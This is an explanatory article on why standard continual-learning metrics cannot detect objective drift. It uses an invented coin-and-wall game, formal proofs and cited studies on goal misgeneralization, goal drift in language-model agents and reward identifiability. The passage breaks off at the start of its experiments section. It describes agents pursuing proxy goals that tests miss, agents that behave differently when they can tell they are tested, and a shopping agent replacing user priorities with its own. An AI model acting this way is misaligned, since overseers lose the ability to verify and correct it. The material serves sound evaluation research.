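# Why standard continual-learning metrics cannot detect objective drift

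## What continual-learning metrics measure and what counts as a change of objective

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on a series of tasks, one after another. For example, a classifier might learn to tell ten kinds of animal apart and later ten kinds of vehicle. Ordinary training mixes the examples from all tasks in random order, whereas a continual learner is trained on the tasks in sequence and, by the fifth, may have little or no access to the data from the first.

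When a network learns tasks in sequence, training on a new task often worsens its performance on old ones. This happens because training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and changes that help with the new task can disrupt what the old ones need. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) cites reports of it in image classifiers, large language models and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions.

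Forgetting is the main worry, so researchers test for it directly by rerunning the model on earlier tasks after each new one. If the old scores hold up, they conclude that the model has kept what it learned. This inference is fair for skills and facts but much weaker for goals, because an agent can keep all its old scores while the goal it pursues in unfamiliar situations changes. The tests can miss this change because their samples come from the earlier tasks.

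### The accuracy matrix

Most of the field still records results in the table that *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced. Each of the T tasks has a test set of examples that come from the same source as its training examples but are never used for training. After the model finishes training on task i, the researcher tests it on all T tasks and writes the accuracies into row i of a table R, so R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Each row belongs to one checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in the sequence, and each column tracks accuracy on one task across checkpoints. Diagonal entries show how well the model did on a task just after learning it, entries below the diagonal show how well it did on tasks it learned earlier, and entries above the diagonal show how well it did on tasks it had yet to learn.

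Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three numbers from the table. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T,i), summed over i = 1, …, T

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) × Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], summed over i = 1, …, T−1

A negative value means that later training did harm, and a large negative value is what people call catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer asks whether earlier tasks gave the model a head start. It takes the score on task i just before the model trains on it and subtracts b(i), the score of the same network at random initialization:

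FWT = (1/(T−1)) × Σ [R(i−1,i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2, …, T

In their experiments on twenty tasks of rotated handwritten digits, with five passes through each task's data, a network trained in the ordinary way ended with an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. Their method, which stores a few old examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them, ended with an average accuracy of 0.89 and a backward transfer of −0.02.

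Backward transfer ignores whatever happened between the diagonal and the last row. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected to this and proposed a forgetting measure that starts from the best past score instead. After training up to task k, the forgetting of an earlier task j is

f(j) = max R(l,j) − R(k,j), with the maximum over l = 1, …, k−1

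and the overall measure F is the mean of f(j) over the k−1 earlier tasks. Their example is a first task on which accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four rounds of training. Forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whereas the backward-transfer calculation finds a loss of only 0.2, because it misses the improvement in the second round. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, a 2026 analysis of language-model fine-tuning, makes the same point in general form: *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) notes that forgetting need not equal backward transfer with the sign reversed. It also starts the maximum at row j, so that scores from before the model learned the task do not count.

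These formulas remain standard. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, lists average performance, forgetting, forward transfer and backward transfer as the four main metrics. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar set for agents, with success rates or rewards in place of accuracy. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) applies them to robot-control models and adds a score for abilities the model had before the sequence began.

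These formulas use only the model's scores on held-out samples of the listed tasks, plus b(i), the score of an untrained network on the same test sets. For an earlier task, the samples come from the same distribution of inputs or episodes as the training data, called here the old-task distribution. Held-out samples guard against memorization because the model was not trained on them, but they are still the same kind of examples as the training data.

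### A coin that always lies at the wall

In an invented example, an agent plays a simple platform game and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In every level, the agent starts on the left and the coin lies against the right-hand wall, placed so that the agent cannot reach the wall without touching the coin. The agent learns three tasks in turn: levels with pits, levels with moving enemies, and levels with ladders. The score is the fraction of held-out levels in which the agent gets the coin.

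| After training on | Pits | Enemies | Ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits | 0.96 | | |
| Enemies | 0.95 | 0.94 | |
| Ladders | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Average accuracy is (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.93)/3 = 0.943. Backward transfer is [(0.96 − 0.96) + (0.94 − 0.94)]/2 = 0. Forgetting is also 0, because the final scores on the two old tasks equal their best earlier scores, 0.96 and 0.94. Forward transfer can't be calculated here because it requires the cells above the diagonal, which are empty, and the scores of an untrained agent. By the usual reading, these results are close to ideal.

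Suppose two agents go through this training, and both seek the coin after the first task. One still seeks it at the end, but the other comes to seek the wall during the second or third task. Suppose also that they are equally good at jumping and climbing, so they fall into the same pits and run into the same enemies. On every test level, the route to the wall is also the route to the coin, so both agents fail on the same levels, pick up the coin on the rest, and produce identical tables. The reward doesn't push the second agent back toward seeking the coin, because during training that agent receives exactly the reward a coin-seeker would.

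If the coin is on a ledge in the middle of a level, off the direct route, the first agent climbs up to it and the second runs past. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, in which the trained agent generally ignored a relocated coin. Follow-up tests suggested that its learned goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The table has no column for levels with the coin in the middle, so it cannot distinguish the two agents. A short formal argument shows that it also cannot distinguish any other two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout the old-task distribution.

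A few unusual levels in the test set would change this, but perhaps not by much. Suppose 2 percent of the pit levels had the coin away from the wall and the wall-seeker missed all of those coins. Its score on the first task would drop from 0.96 to about 0.94, and a researcher would most likely attribute the drop to ordinary forgetting.

### Later refinements

Researchers have found many faults in these metrics and fixed many of them. Most of the fixes change when to score the model or how to combine the scores, but not where the test samples come from.

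*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages accuracy over every entry on and below the diagonal, instead of only the last row, and extends backward transfer in the same way. For the coin table, both agents get an accuracy of 0.947 and a backward transfer of −0.003, which reflects the brief dip to 0.95.

Testing only at the end of each task can also hide trouble in between. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested their models after every single training step and discovered what they call the stability gap: when a new task begins, accuracy on old tasks plunges and then partly recovers before the usual test takes place. To capture this they define min-ACC, which takes the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any point since the model learned it and averages these minima. Worst-case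 accuracy then combines min-ACC with accuracy on the current task:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × (current-task accuracy) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

On an image benchmark with twenty tasks, a network that rehearsed stored examples had a final average accuracy of 32.9 percent, but its min-ACC was 0.5 percent and its worst-case accuracy 4.1 percent. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who relies on a system while it is still learning. However, min-ACC and worst-case accuracy do not distinguish the coin-seeker from the wall-seeker. Calculated from the three rows above, they are 0.945 and 0.940 for both agents, and testing at every step would only add more points at which the two score alike. De Lange and colleagues observe that evaluation tasks are typically chosen to match the training tasks.

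Some refinements change how a drop in accuracy is interpreted. In *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier that guesses at random. Its accuracy falls from 50 to 10 percent as tasks add new classes, and the standard formula gives it a forgetting score of 16 percent, although it never learned anything. They propose rescaling the scores by those of the random guesser.

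In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also examine the probabilities behind each answer. Two classifiers may both get an image wrong while one gives the true label a probability of 0.48 and the other 0.05. Both score zero for accuracy on that image, although the first has nearly retained the answer. Their conclusion that models with identical accuracy matrices can differ substantially in how much knowledge they retain comes closest to the problem of objective drift. But their six new measures still use the old tasks' test sets. On old levels, a wall-seeker can give moving right the same high probability as a coin-seeker does, so even the full probabilities may match.

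The best-known toolkit for reinforcement learning is CORA, a set of benchmarks and metrics from Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021). It replaces accuracy with expected return, the total reward in an episode. At regular intervals, CORA pauses training, runs ten test episodes on every task in the sequence and records the mean return. Its forgetting metric follows that of Chaudhry and colleagues, but is divided by the largest return on the task so that games with different point scales can be compared. Its forward-transfer metric compares the agent's return on a task before training on it with the return of an untrained agent.

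Some of CORA's benchmarks do test agents on unfamiliar material. In Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, they train on easier versions and are tested on harder ones. These tests could happen to expose a change of goal, depending on what varies between training and testing. New terrain and tougher enemies test the agent's skill. If the level generator always puts the coin at the wall, testing on ten thousand new levels reveals no more about the agent's goal than testing on two hundred.

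*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that is not based on the old tasks. It questions whether a learner should retain everything, and it judges the learner by average lifelong error, which is the mean error on the next observation over the learner's whole life. If coins began to appear in the middle of levels, a wall-seeker would soon make errors. But those errors appear only when the environment happens to change, after the agent has already acted on the wrong goal. Until then, both agents get the same score.

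### Objective and objective drift

The everyday sense of "goal" is too loose for measurement, so here an agent's objective means the goal that best explains and predicts its choices across a stated range of situations, including some it did not train on. This definition concerns behaviour and makes no claim about inner wishes. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that it makes sense to attribute goals to a complex system if doing so yields useful predictions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) likewise defines an agent's preferences by which of two objects it reaches first in mazes unlike those it trained on.

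Langosco and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. They distinguish the intended objective, the reward that the designers train on, from the behavioral objective, the reward that the agent appears to pursue. To infer the latter from a trajectory τ (a record of states and actions), one considers a set of candidate rewards R and applies Bayes' rule:

probability of R given τ ∝ (probability of τ if the agent pursues R) × (prior probability of R)

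They also require the trajectory to be more probable, on average, for some goal-directed agent than for an unoptimized device that just runs a fixed policy. An agent that acts at random has no objective in this sense, so asking whether its objective has changed is meaningless.

Whether two objectives differ depends on the stated range of situations. If the range includes only levels with the coin at the wall, then "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" predict the same choices, and there is no fact about which of them the agent pursues. If the range includes coins in any position, the two are different objectives. People deploy agents to handle situations beyond the test set, so the range that matters is the one the agent will face. This answers the objection that the change is an artefact of the wider range. Because the result depends on the range, anyone who reports a change of objective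 should state which range they used.

Objective drift is a change in an agent's objective caused by further learning, whether or not its old-task scores change. It is defined by comparing two checkpoints over the same range. An agent that sought the wall from the first task onwards has not drifted. It shows goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training distribution, which Langosco and colleagues studied. Reaching the wall is a proxy goal here because pursuing it produces nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. Drift can move an agent from the intended goal to a proxy, from one proxy to another, or from a proxy back to the intended goal.

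Objective drift differs from lost skill. A coin-seeking agent that forgets how to jump will fall into pits, and its score will collapse even though its objective hasn't changed. Langosco and colleagues likewise distinguish failures of capability from failures of goal. They consider the latter potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A falling score doesn't always mean that knowledge is lost, either. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that scores often fall because a model gets worse at applying knowledge it still has. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, a language model that was learning facts about new people lost its recall of one set of old facts, partly regained it without seeing them again, and only later forgot them slowly.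 A model can also score highly after its objective has changed, so its score doesn't reliably show what has changed.

"Concept drift", despite the similar name, is a change in the data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines it as a change over time in the joint probability of inputs X and correct answers y. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) writes the condition as P_t(X,y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X,y) for two moments a time w apart. The change may be in which inputs appear or in which answers are correct for them. If the game's makers start putting coins in the middle of levels, that is concept drift, even if the agent's weights stay fixed. Objective drift is a change in the agent, and it can happen without any change in the old tasks. A shift in the data can reveal a change of objective that happened long before.

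A language-model agent can also drift from its instructions within one long session. Arike and colleagues told models in a simulated investment firm to pursue one aim, such as low carbon emissions, and then exposed them to news and emails that favoured another, such as profit. They measured how much less of the budget each model put in stocks that suited its assigned aim than it did in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that newer models resist such pressure better but can still drift when they take over a session in which another agent has already drifted. In these experiments the weights stay fixed and only the text of the session changes, so a fresh session starts from the original instructions. Objective drift is a change in the weights, so it carries over into every later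 session.

Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses "objective drift" for shopping agents that replace the user's priorities with their own while handling a single request. The test used five shopping tasks, each with two preferences that the user had not ranked (for laptops, lighter weight and longer battery life), and ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol ten times per task with each order of the two. In 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other, the model bought whichever inspected product was best on the preference listed first. Under the definition used here, this is a failure to follow instructions, since no learning took place between the runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing lacks any general criterion for goal drift, and notes that such drift is hard to tell from sensible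 adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence. The distinction also matters for drift through learning, since an agent that learns to walk left around a pit on its way to the coin has changed its plan but not its objective.

A network's internal representations can also change without a change in its objective. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift, a term from neuroscience, as change in the neural representation of a task without any change in performance on it. For example, a network may change how it encodes coins and walls but still choose coins wherever they are. Such a change counts as objective drift only if it alters which goal best predicts the agent's choices somewhere in the stated range.

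## The formal argument that unchanged scores leave the objective open

The coin-seeker and the wall-seeker produce identical score tables because they act identically on every test level. A proof of a few lines shows the same for any two agents that differ only in situations the tests leave out. A second version covers agents that act differently on a few test levels, and it limits how much their scores can differ.

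### Why the tables are equal

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. (For a classifier, the situation is an image and the action is a label.) Take two policies, π and π′, and an old task j whose test levels come from the distribution D(j). Suppose π and π′ give the same action probabilities in every situation that can arise during those test episodes, but may differ elsewhere.

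Sampling a level from D(j) sets the first situation, and the sampling doesn't depend on the policy. In that situation, both policies choose each action with the same probability. The rules of the game then turn the situation and the action into a second situation, and those rules don't depend on the policy either. So the second situation has the same probabilities under π and π′. The same reasoning applies to the third situation and to every later one, which makes each possible episode equally probable under the two policies. The score on task j is an average over episodes of some number calculated from the episode, such as 1 for getting the coin and 0 for missing it. Since the episodes have the same probabilities, the averages are equal:

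score of π on task j = score of π′ on task j

If the checkpoints of two training runs agree in this way, row by row, on all the tasks learned so far, then every entry R(i,j) on or below the diagonal is the same in both tables. Average accuracy and backward transfer use only these entries, and so does forgetting if its maximum starts at row j. All three metrics are therefore equal for the two runs, as is any other metric computed from these entries alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if some quantity is the same for two reward functions, anything computed from that quantity is also the same for both.

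The proof concerns true averages. Measured scores come from a finite sample of levels, so even two copies of one policy might score 0.950 and 0.947 on different samples. If both run on the same levels with the same random numbers, their measured scores match too.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe this kind of failure in terms of identification. A metric M does not identify a property φ if there are two policies A and B such that

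M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

They propose analysing the actions an agent takes as well as its final results. They cite a robot-control experiment by Seyde and others in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off earned as much reward as ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks. Such a controller could damage a real robot, and a record of its actions would show the problem immediately. But a record of actions on the old levels would not distinguish the two coin-game agents, because the proof shows that every episode on those levels, and not only the score, is equally probable under both agents.

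The proof shows only that an objective can change while the scores stay the same. Experiments are needed to determine how often training produces such a change.

### When a few test levels separate the goals

Suppose that a share α of the test episodes on an old task are distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. Suppose also that the drift changes the agent's behaviour only in those episodes and costs at most C in each. The change in the score is then

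score before − score after = (1 − α) × 0 + α × (average loss in distinguishing episodes) ≤ αC

Average accuracy is a mean of such scores, so it also changes by at most αC if no task has a share of distinguishing episodes larger than α. The same limit holds for backward transfer and forgetting, provided the drift never raises an old score. If the drift raises some old scores and lowers others, the limit is 2αC.

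Whether anyone can detect a shift of this size depends on the number of test episodes. Let α be 0.001, C be 1 and the success rate be near 0.95, and let the test run 10,000 episodes. The drift lowers the expected score by at most 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22 points, more than twice the shift. Comparing two checkpoints adds the error of a second measurement. If each runs on its own sample of levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, and each would need roughly 380,000 episodes before the shift equalled two standard errors. Many tests are far smaller than this. CORA runs ten episodes per task at each evaluation, and a success rate of 0.95 measured on ten episodes has a standard error of 6.9 points.

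It is better to run both checkpoints on the same 10,000 levels and compare the results level by level, which keeps information that the averages discard. About ten of the levels are distinguishing. If nothing else about the agent has changed, the later checkpoint will fail on about ten levels where the earlier one succeeded, and will succeed on none where the earlier one failed. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of ten losses and no gains would be about one in a thousand.

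Real training also changes the agent's skills a little. Suppose such changes turn 100 successes into failures and 100 failures into successes. Adding the ten losses from drift gives 110 losses and 100 gains, a gap that chance could easily produce. The totals therefore no longer reveal the drift, but the comparison still narrows 10,000 recordings down to 110, and in about ten of those the agent runs past a coin. Someone who watched 100 recordings picked at random would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a distinguishing level. Cherep and colleagues likewise warn that reviewing a small sample of an agent's runs is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. If α is zero, neither method will find anything.

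### Rare situations also provide little correction

A situation too rare to affect the test score may also be too rare to affect training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. Let U be the reward function of the intended goal and Ũ that of the proxy (R already stands for the accuracy matrix). Let V_U(π; θ) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, of policy π on level θ under U.

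A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

argmax V_Ũ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_U(π; θ)

A level is distinguishing by a margin c if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than c short of the best possible result on the intended goal:

V_U(π; θ) < max V_U(π′; θ) − c, for some π in argmax V_Ũ

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also write this margin as C, but it is a minimum loss, whereas C in the bound above is a maximum. The second definition requires only one such policy because others may do well by luck. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the wall and the coin lies on one of them, some wall-seeking policies will pick it up.

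In the theorem, rewards are scaled so that totals lie between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels is distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β. Training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable, but there is no guarantee which one. Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

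V_U(π; deployment) < max V_U(π′; deployment) − βc

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy on every level and loses more than c on each distinguishing level. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, within the tolerance ε. In deployment, it loses more than c on a share β of the levels. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training but more than 0.72 in deployment.

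The training half of this proof is the αC bound with C set to 1. If distinguishing levels are too rare to lower an agent's scores noticeably, they may also be too rare for the reward to correct its objective. In continual learning the problem can be worse, because the agent may no longer train on the old levels.

Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy exists within the tolerance, but not that training will find it, because the theorem does not model how real learning methods favour some solutions over others. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training produced policies that pursued the proxy goal when levels that distinguish it from the true goal were rare. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

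The tolerance ε matters only when some training levels are distinguishing. If none are, even perfect training has the same weakness. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if a method may output any agent that is optimal in training, then in such an environment it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two goals lead to different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. A model that switched from the first goal to the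 second during later training would keep its accuracy on the old test set.

### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Closer analysis of the agent's behaviour on old tasks may not be enough to recover its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, but a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

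More data does not remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible for an observer with unlimited data. One family of them comes from potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

U₂(s, a, s′) = U₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change that amount, so the best policy stays the same. An agent could thus get a bonus for every step towards the coin, or no such bonus, and behave identically.

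Potential shaping is harmless because it preserves the best policy in any environment, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* also describes an ambiguity that matters here. If the observer sees only the episodes that an optimal agent produces, the rewards in states the agent never visits can take almost any value, as long as they are not attractive enough to draw the agent off its usual path. Even that restriction disappears for states the agent cannot reach from the old levels, such as those in a level with the coin on a ledge. The old behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward for taking that coin.

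A change in the rules of the environment can have the same effect. Suppose a jump lands on either of two platforms with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 on either platform, and a second gives 11 on the first platform and −9 on the other. Both average 1 per jump, so the same behaviour is best under both. If the physics change so that nine jumps in ten land on the second platform, the averages become 1 and −7, and an agent with the second reward function should stop jumping. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value in the new one. The result applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in this example.

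Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there is no need to single out one reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, so it doesn't change the objective under the definition used here. The ambiguity matters when goals agree on the old tasks but disagree elsewhere in the stated range. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing the agent in suitably different environments can narrow the possibilities. Amin and Singh showed this earlier for an observer who chooses the environments, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

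### What old behaviour implies about a new situation

Even when an observer knows an agent's goal, the agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will do next, because the observer still doesn't know its beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer from that behaviour.

The argument relies on several assumptions. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will give the highest expected utility. The model is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer has data on the results of every decision there, including the utility the agent is maximizing. Finally, the new situation differs from training in a known way, with some variable now held at a fixed value, and the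 agent knows this.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and it may depend on blood pressure, Z, which is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the system nor the observer can see a patient's type. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table lists the outcomes in the training data, followed by the outcomes that two possible world models, A and B, predict for patients on the second drug.

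| Type | Z in training | Treatment 0, training | Treatment 1, training | A: treatment 0, Z fixed | A: treatment 1, Z fixed | B: treatment 0, Z fixed | B: treatment 1, Z fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

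Both models fit the training data exactly and favour treatment 1 there by 0.6 to 0.4. For patients on the second drug, model A favours treatment 1 by 0.8 to 0.2, whereas model B favours treatment 0 by 0.8 to 0.4. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the new value, but differ on the other three types because the data don't show how those patients respond when Z is 1.

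Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. With a yes-or-no outcome and no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the agent won't choose decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z=z, Y=1) − [P_d*(Z=z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(Z=z)] > 0

where z is the new fixed value and P_d is the probability of an event in the training data under decision d. The formula compares the worst case for d with the best case for d*. The first term counts only good outcomes that d has already produced at Z = z and assumes that everyone else does badly. The bracket counts the same good outcomes for d* and assumes that everyone else does well.

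The calculation for ruling out treatment 0 gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the one for treatment 1 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. The agent's expected advantage from treatment 1 could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, and model B attains the lower limit. As with α, the width of this range depends on how well the old data cover the new situation. Here the width is 1.2 because only 40 percent of training patients already had Z = 1. If 95 percent had, it would be 0.1.

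Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's predictions may be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the two numbers fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can never rule out any decision.

For objective drift, the most important assumption is that the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that maximizes a different quantity, Y*, instead of Y. If Y* is 1 in at least 90 percent of the cases where Y is 1, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, the two numbers become −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects Y* to Y, both fall to −1, and the observer can conclude nothing about the agent's choice from the old data. A wall-seeker's utility matches a coin-seeker's perfectly on the old levels, but a perfect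 match there only restores the original range of possible choices.

### When old scores would reveal the change

Old scores can reveal drift if the old tests include enough situations where the old and new objectives lead to different behavior. In the earlier example, the coin was away from the wall in 2 percent of the pit levels, and the score dropped by 2 points. With 10,000 episodes per checkpoint, that drop is more than six standard errors. A researcher would notice it but might mistake it for ordinary forgetting.

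The test must also score those situations by the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training, every agent that is optimal under the evaluator's feedback will reproduce them. The same problem can affect a test set. Suppose the engineer who labels code always misses one kind of flaw, and 2 percent of the test programs have it. A model that switches from judging correctness to predicting the engineer's verdict would then gain up to 2 points of accuracy, and the change would look like an improvement.

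Old tests can also reveal drift when it harms behaviour they measure. An agent that starts to seek gems scattered around the level may run out of time before it reaches the coin, or an update that changes the goal may also damage the agent's ability to jump. In either case, old scores fall even if the coin is always at the wall.

Unchanged scores are some evidence against drift. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an update changed the objective, that half of such changes would lower the old scores, and that an update without drift never would. If the scores do not fall, the chance of drift drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. That remaining 11 percent is all drift that the tests cannot detect, so repeating them would not reduce it. A team that rejects every checkpoint whose old scores fall would likewise remove only the drift that the tests can detect. Replaying old examples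 during training probably has the same limitation, since it counteracts only changes that raise the error on those examples.

If an agent can tell when it is being tested, its test scores may not show how it behaves in real use, even on old levels. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite amount of behavioural evidence may fail to identify such an agent's objective, because the usual methods of inference assume that behaviour doesn't depend on how the data are collected. In the equality proof, a test level and the same level in real use then count as different situations, and the agent's policy can differ between them.

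### Forward transfer as a partial exception

Forward transfer uses scores on tasks the agent has not yet learned. The levels in those tasks lie outside the old-task distribution, so the equality proof does not apply to them unless the two policies also agree there. If the fourth task in the coin game had coins on ledges, the coin-seeker might score 0.90 before training on it and the wall-seeker 0.10.

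But the score depends on the new task's reward, which may differ from the goal the agent was supposed to keep. Suppose the fourth task is a race that rewards the agent for touching the wall, with coins along the way as distractions. The coin-seeker might score 0.40, the wall-seeker 0.95 and an untrained agent 0.05. Subtracting the untrained score gives forward transfer of 0.35 for the coin-seeker and 0.90 for the wall-seeker, so the agent that drifted is rated a much better learner.

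Forward transfer is also a poor record of when the change happened, because for each task it uses only the score from just before training on that task began. If the fourth task has coins on ledges and the agent scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10 on it after the first, second and third tasks, the full column would place the change during the third. Forward transfer keeps only the 0.10 and averages it with the results for other tasks, so the low score looks like a lack of preparation for the fourth. To look for drift in the upper half of the table, a researcher would need to score it by the old goal and check that the agent had the skills to succeed.

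### Whether an agent has a goal beyond its behaviour

A sceptic might object that this argument assumes a hidden goal behind the behaviour. If a goal is just a summary of what an agent does, then two agents that behave identically on the old tasks have the same goal, and the objective has not drifted.

Under the definition used here, an objective is a summary of behaviour, including the behaviour outside the old tasks that the sceptic leaves out. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible change in the environment. Two such maps can assign the same policy to the old environment and different policies to a new one. A trained network's weights already determine these further policies, such as how it will respond to a coin on a ledge, even if nobody ever runs that level.

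Testing an agent in new situations doesn't settle which goal it has either, because many goals will fit any finite set of choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behavioural experiments could, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The environment must be fully observable, the agent must maximize its utility perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Trained networks do not generalize perfectly, so an experimenter can seldom expect to identify a unique goal.

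Showing that an objective has changed takes less evidence than identifying the new one. Suppose an earlier checkpoint takes the coin from the ledge in 95 levels out of 100, and a later one does so in only 10, though it climbs just as well when climbing is the only way to the wall. The goal "reach the coin" predicts the earlier checkpoint's choices well but the later one's badly. This is good evidence of drift, even if nobody can tell whether the new goal is to reach the wall or to move right.

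A change of belief can still produce the same choices as a change of goal, as the medical example suggests. An agent that came to expect ledges to collapse would also leave the coins on them alone, but still seek coins everywhere else. More varied levels can distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that still sought coins would pick up one on solid ground halfway to the wall.

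## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents trained in sequence

Before anyone tested how a second round of training changes an agent's goals, researchers asked the simpler question of whether an agent with excellent scores can be pursuing the wrong goal.

### Wrong goals after one round of training

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game much like the one in the coin example. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

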